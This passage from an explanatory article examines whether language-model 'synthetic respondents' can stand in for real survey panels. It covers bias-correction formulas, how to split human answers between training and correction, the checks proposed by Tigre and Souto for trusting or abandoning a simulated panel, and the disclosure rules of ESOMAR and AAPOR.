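Without correction, all four methods had a larger average error than a crude baseline of random answers and, for diet, the previous day's intake (24%). The tuned correction's success came mostly from the human answers. The average $\lambda$ was between 0.05 and 0.3, so the formula gave the simulation little weight. A random sample of 100 people already has no systematic error, and the simulation added the equivalent of only one to seven interviews on average, and 14 at best, on diet. The plain version of the formula did worse than using the human answers alone.

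Krsteski and colleagues also tested how to divide 1,000 human answers between training the model and correcting its estimates. The same answers can't be used for both, because a model will look too accurate on answers it has learned from. On the diet question, bias was lowest when 20% of the answers were used for training and 80% for correction. Bias averaged 1.2% when 20% or less were used for training, and 3.0% when 60% or more were. Training on more answers improved precision slightly more, by 1.2% instead of 0.3%. These differences are small and come from one question, so the exact split matters less than the general advice to keep most of the human answers for correction. The study used three small open models and GPT-4o mini, so a stronger model might help more.

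Applying one correction to everyone can make the estimates for some groups less accurate. On the diet question, it reduced the bias for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. The bias also fell for five other groups that the researchers checked. An overall correction adjusts every group's estimate according to the average error, so it can make a nearly accurate estimate worse. A claim about a 2% minority therefore needs a correction based on that minority's own answers, and the tester again has to collect enough of those answers.

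### When to trust, correct or abandon a simulated panel

Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, turn these ideas into a rule for businesses. The authors, who work at the companies Recast and Dell, distinguish two kinds of error. A simulated panel may contain the wrong mix of people, or it may give the wrong answers for the right people. Changing the weights can fix only the first. They propose three checks, in order of cost:

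- Do the simulated people resemble the target population? After weighting to match it, 10,000 profiles may carry only as much information as 100. Below this level, 1% of the original number, the rule is to abandon the panel. Above 10%, the overlap is adequate.
- Do different language models rank the groups in the same order? If the correlation between any two rankings is below 0.5, the rule is again to abandon the panel.
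- Do the predictions track real answers within each group? This check needs interviews. It uses the slope of a line that predicts real answers from simulated ones, which should be between 0.5 and 1.5 in every group.

The first two checks can rule a panel out, but only comparing its answers with human answers can justify trusting it. The result applies only to the type of question, population and model version tested. For instance, digital twins of about 2,000 Americans passed when predicting whether people would buy grocery products, with slopes of 0.80 to 0.93 across age, race and income groups. The slopes fell to between 0.21 and 0.28 when the target was high-income shoppers.

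Correction needs more than interviews. The company must have a list of everyone it invited, know who answered, and have some information about those who didn't. It can then give extra weight to respondents who resemble the people who stayed silent:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\hat\mu_i+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(y_i-\hat\mu_i)\right]$$

Here $M$ is the number of people invited, $\hat\mu_i$ is the predicted answer for person $i$, $R_i$ is 1 if person $i$ responded and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the estimated chance that person $i$ would respond. If everyone is equally likely to respond and $\hat\mu_i$ is the language model's prediction, the formula is the simple correction described above.

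Tigre and Souto tested the formula by hiding some answers from a real survey in which people rated political parties from 0 to 100. When the chance of a hidden answer depended on known traits, the average error was at most 0.03 points. When it depended on the answer itself, the estimates were 5.3 to 5.7 points off, and the 95% confidence intervals almost never contained the true value. This is a serious limit for political research, because some people may refuse surveys out of distrust in institutions, and simulation cannot reveal what they would have answered.

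The rule is a useful start, but its third check can miss large errors. Adding 20 points to every simulated answer leaves the slope unchanged, so a panel could pass while being 20 points wrong. A user should also check the levels. The paper's limits are applied inconsistently too. In a worked example, the panel is abandoned for a group with a slope of 0.48, but only "corrected" for high-income shoppers, whose slopes are much lower. The second check can justify rejecting a panel but not trusting it, since models can agree on a wrong ranking.

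The paper also withdraws its authors' earlier correction method. The method's central term canceled out algebraically, so what it had learned about the model's errors never affected the result. It had seemed to work because the average of the real answers supplied most of the estimate. A buyer can check for this problem by asking the vendor to replace the model's predictions with random numbers. If the "corrected" result is just as accurate, the simulation isn't improving the estimate.

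### What professional bodies ask for

Professional guidance is mostly about disclosure. ESOMAR, an international association for market research, publishes 20 questions for buyers of AI-based services. According to the survey software firm Voxco, they cover topics including the supplier's credentials, the AI's purpose, transparency and human oversight. One of the questions, what has worked less well in practice and why, is a good one to put to a seller of simulated respondents.

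The questions are voluntary, and vendors write their own answers. For example, Toluna, which generates synthetic data, explains its own products in *20 questions to help buyers of AI-based services* (2025). Such a document can help a buyer prepare for a sales meeting, but it isn't an independent evaluation. ESOMAR and the International Chamber of Commerce also revised their joint code of conduct in 2025 to reflect the growing use of synthetic data, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *ESOMAR announces major update to the ICC/ESOMAR International Code* (2025).

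AAPOR, the American pollsters' association, has more specific rules. Its *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) requires researchers to describe how they generated any AI responses, publish the exact instructions they gave chatbots, and acknowledge the limitations of their AI tools. If Heartland Forward had followed these rules, its release would have explained how Aaru produced the answers.

Under its amended code, AAPOR also expects researchers to supply some details within 30 days of a request, including the number of people behind each subgroup estimate and enough information to repeat any statistical modeling. A reader who doubts a claim about a 2% minority can ask how many of its members the pollster interviewed. Researchers should also share their data, though they may withhold it for up to a year, and those who commission published research can give reasons for never releasing it.

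None of this is law. AAPOR's code binds only those who subscribe to it, though the association can formally investigate alleged violations. The advice from Rothschild and colleagues, including their recommendation to set accuracy thresholds before using a model, does not necessarily represent the views of AAPOR's council.

Even full compliance with the code wouldn't show that a simulation is accurate. Researchers can satisfy the item on human validation by stating that the information is unknown or unavailable. AAPOR (2026) says it will review the code more often than every five years because AI is changing quickly. In the meantime, buyers can write stricter terms into their contracts, such as a sealed forecast of a future survey's results and the right to publish a comparison of the forecast with those results.
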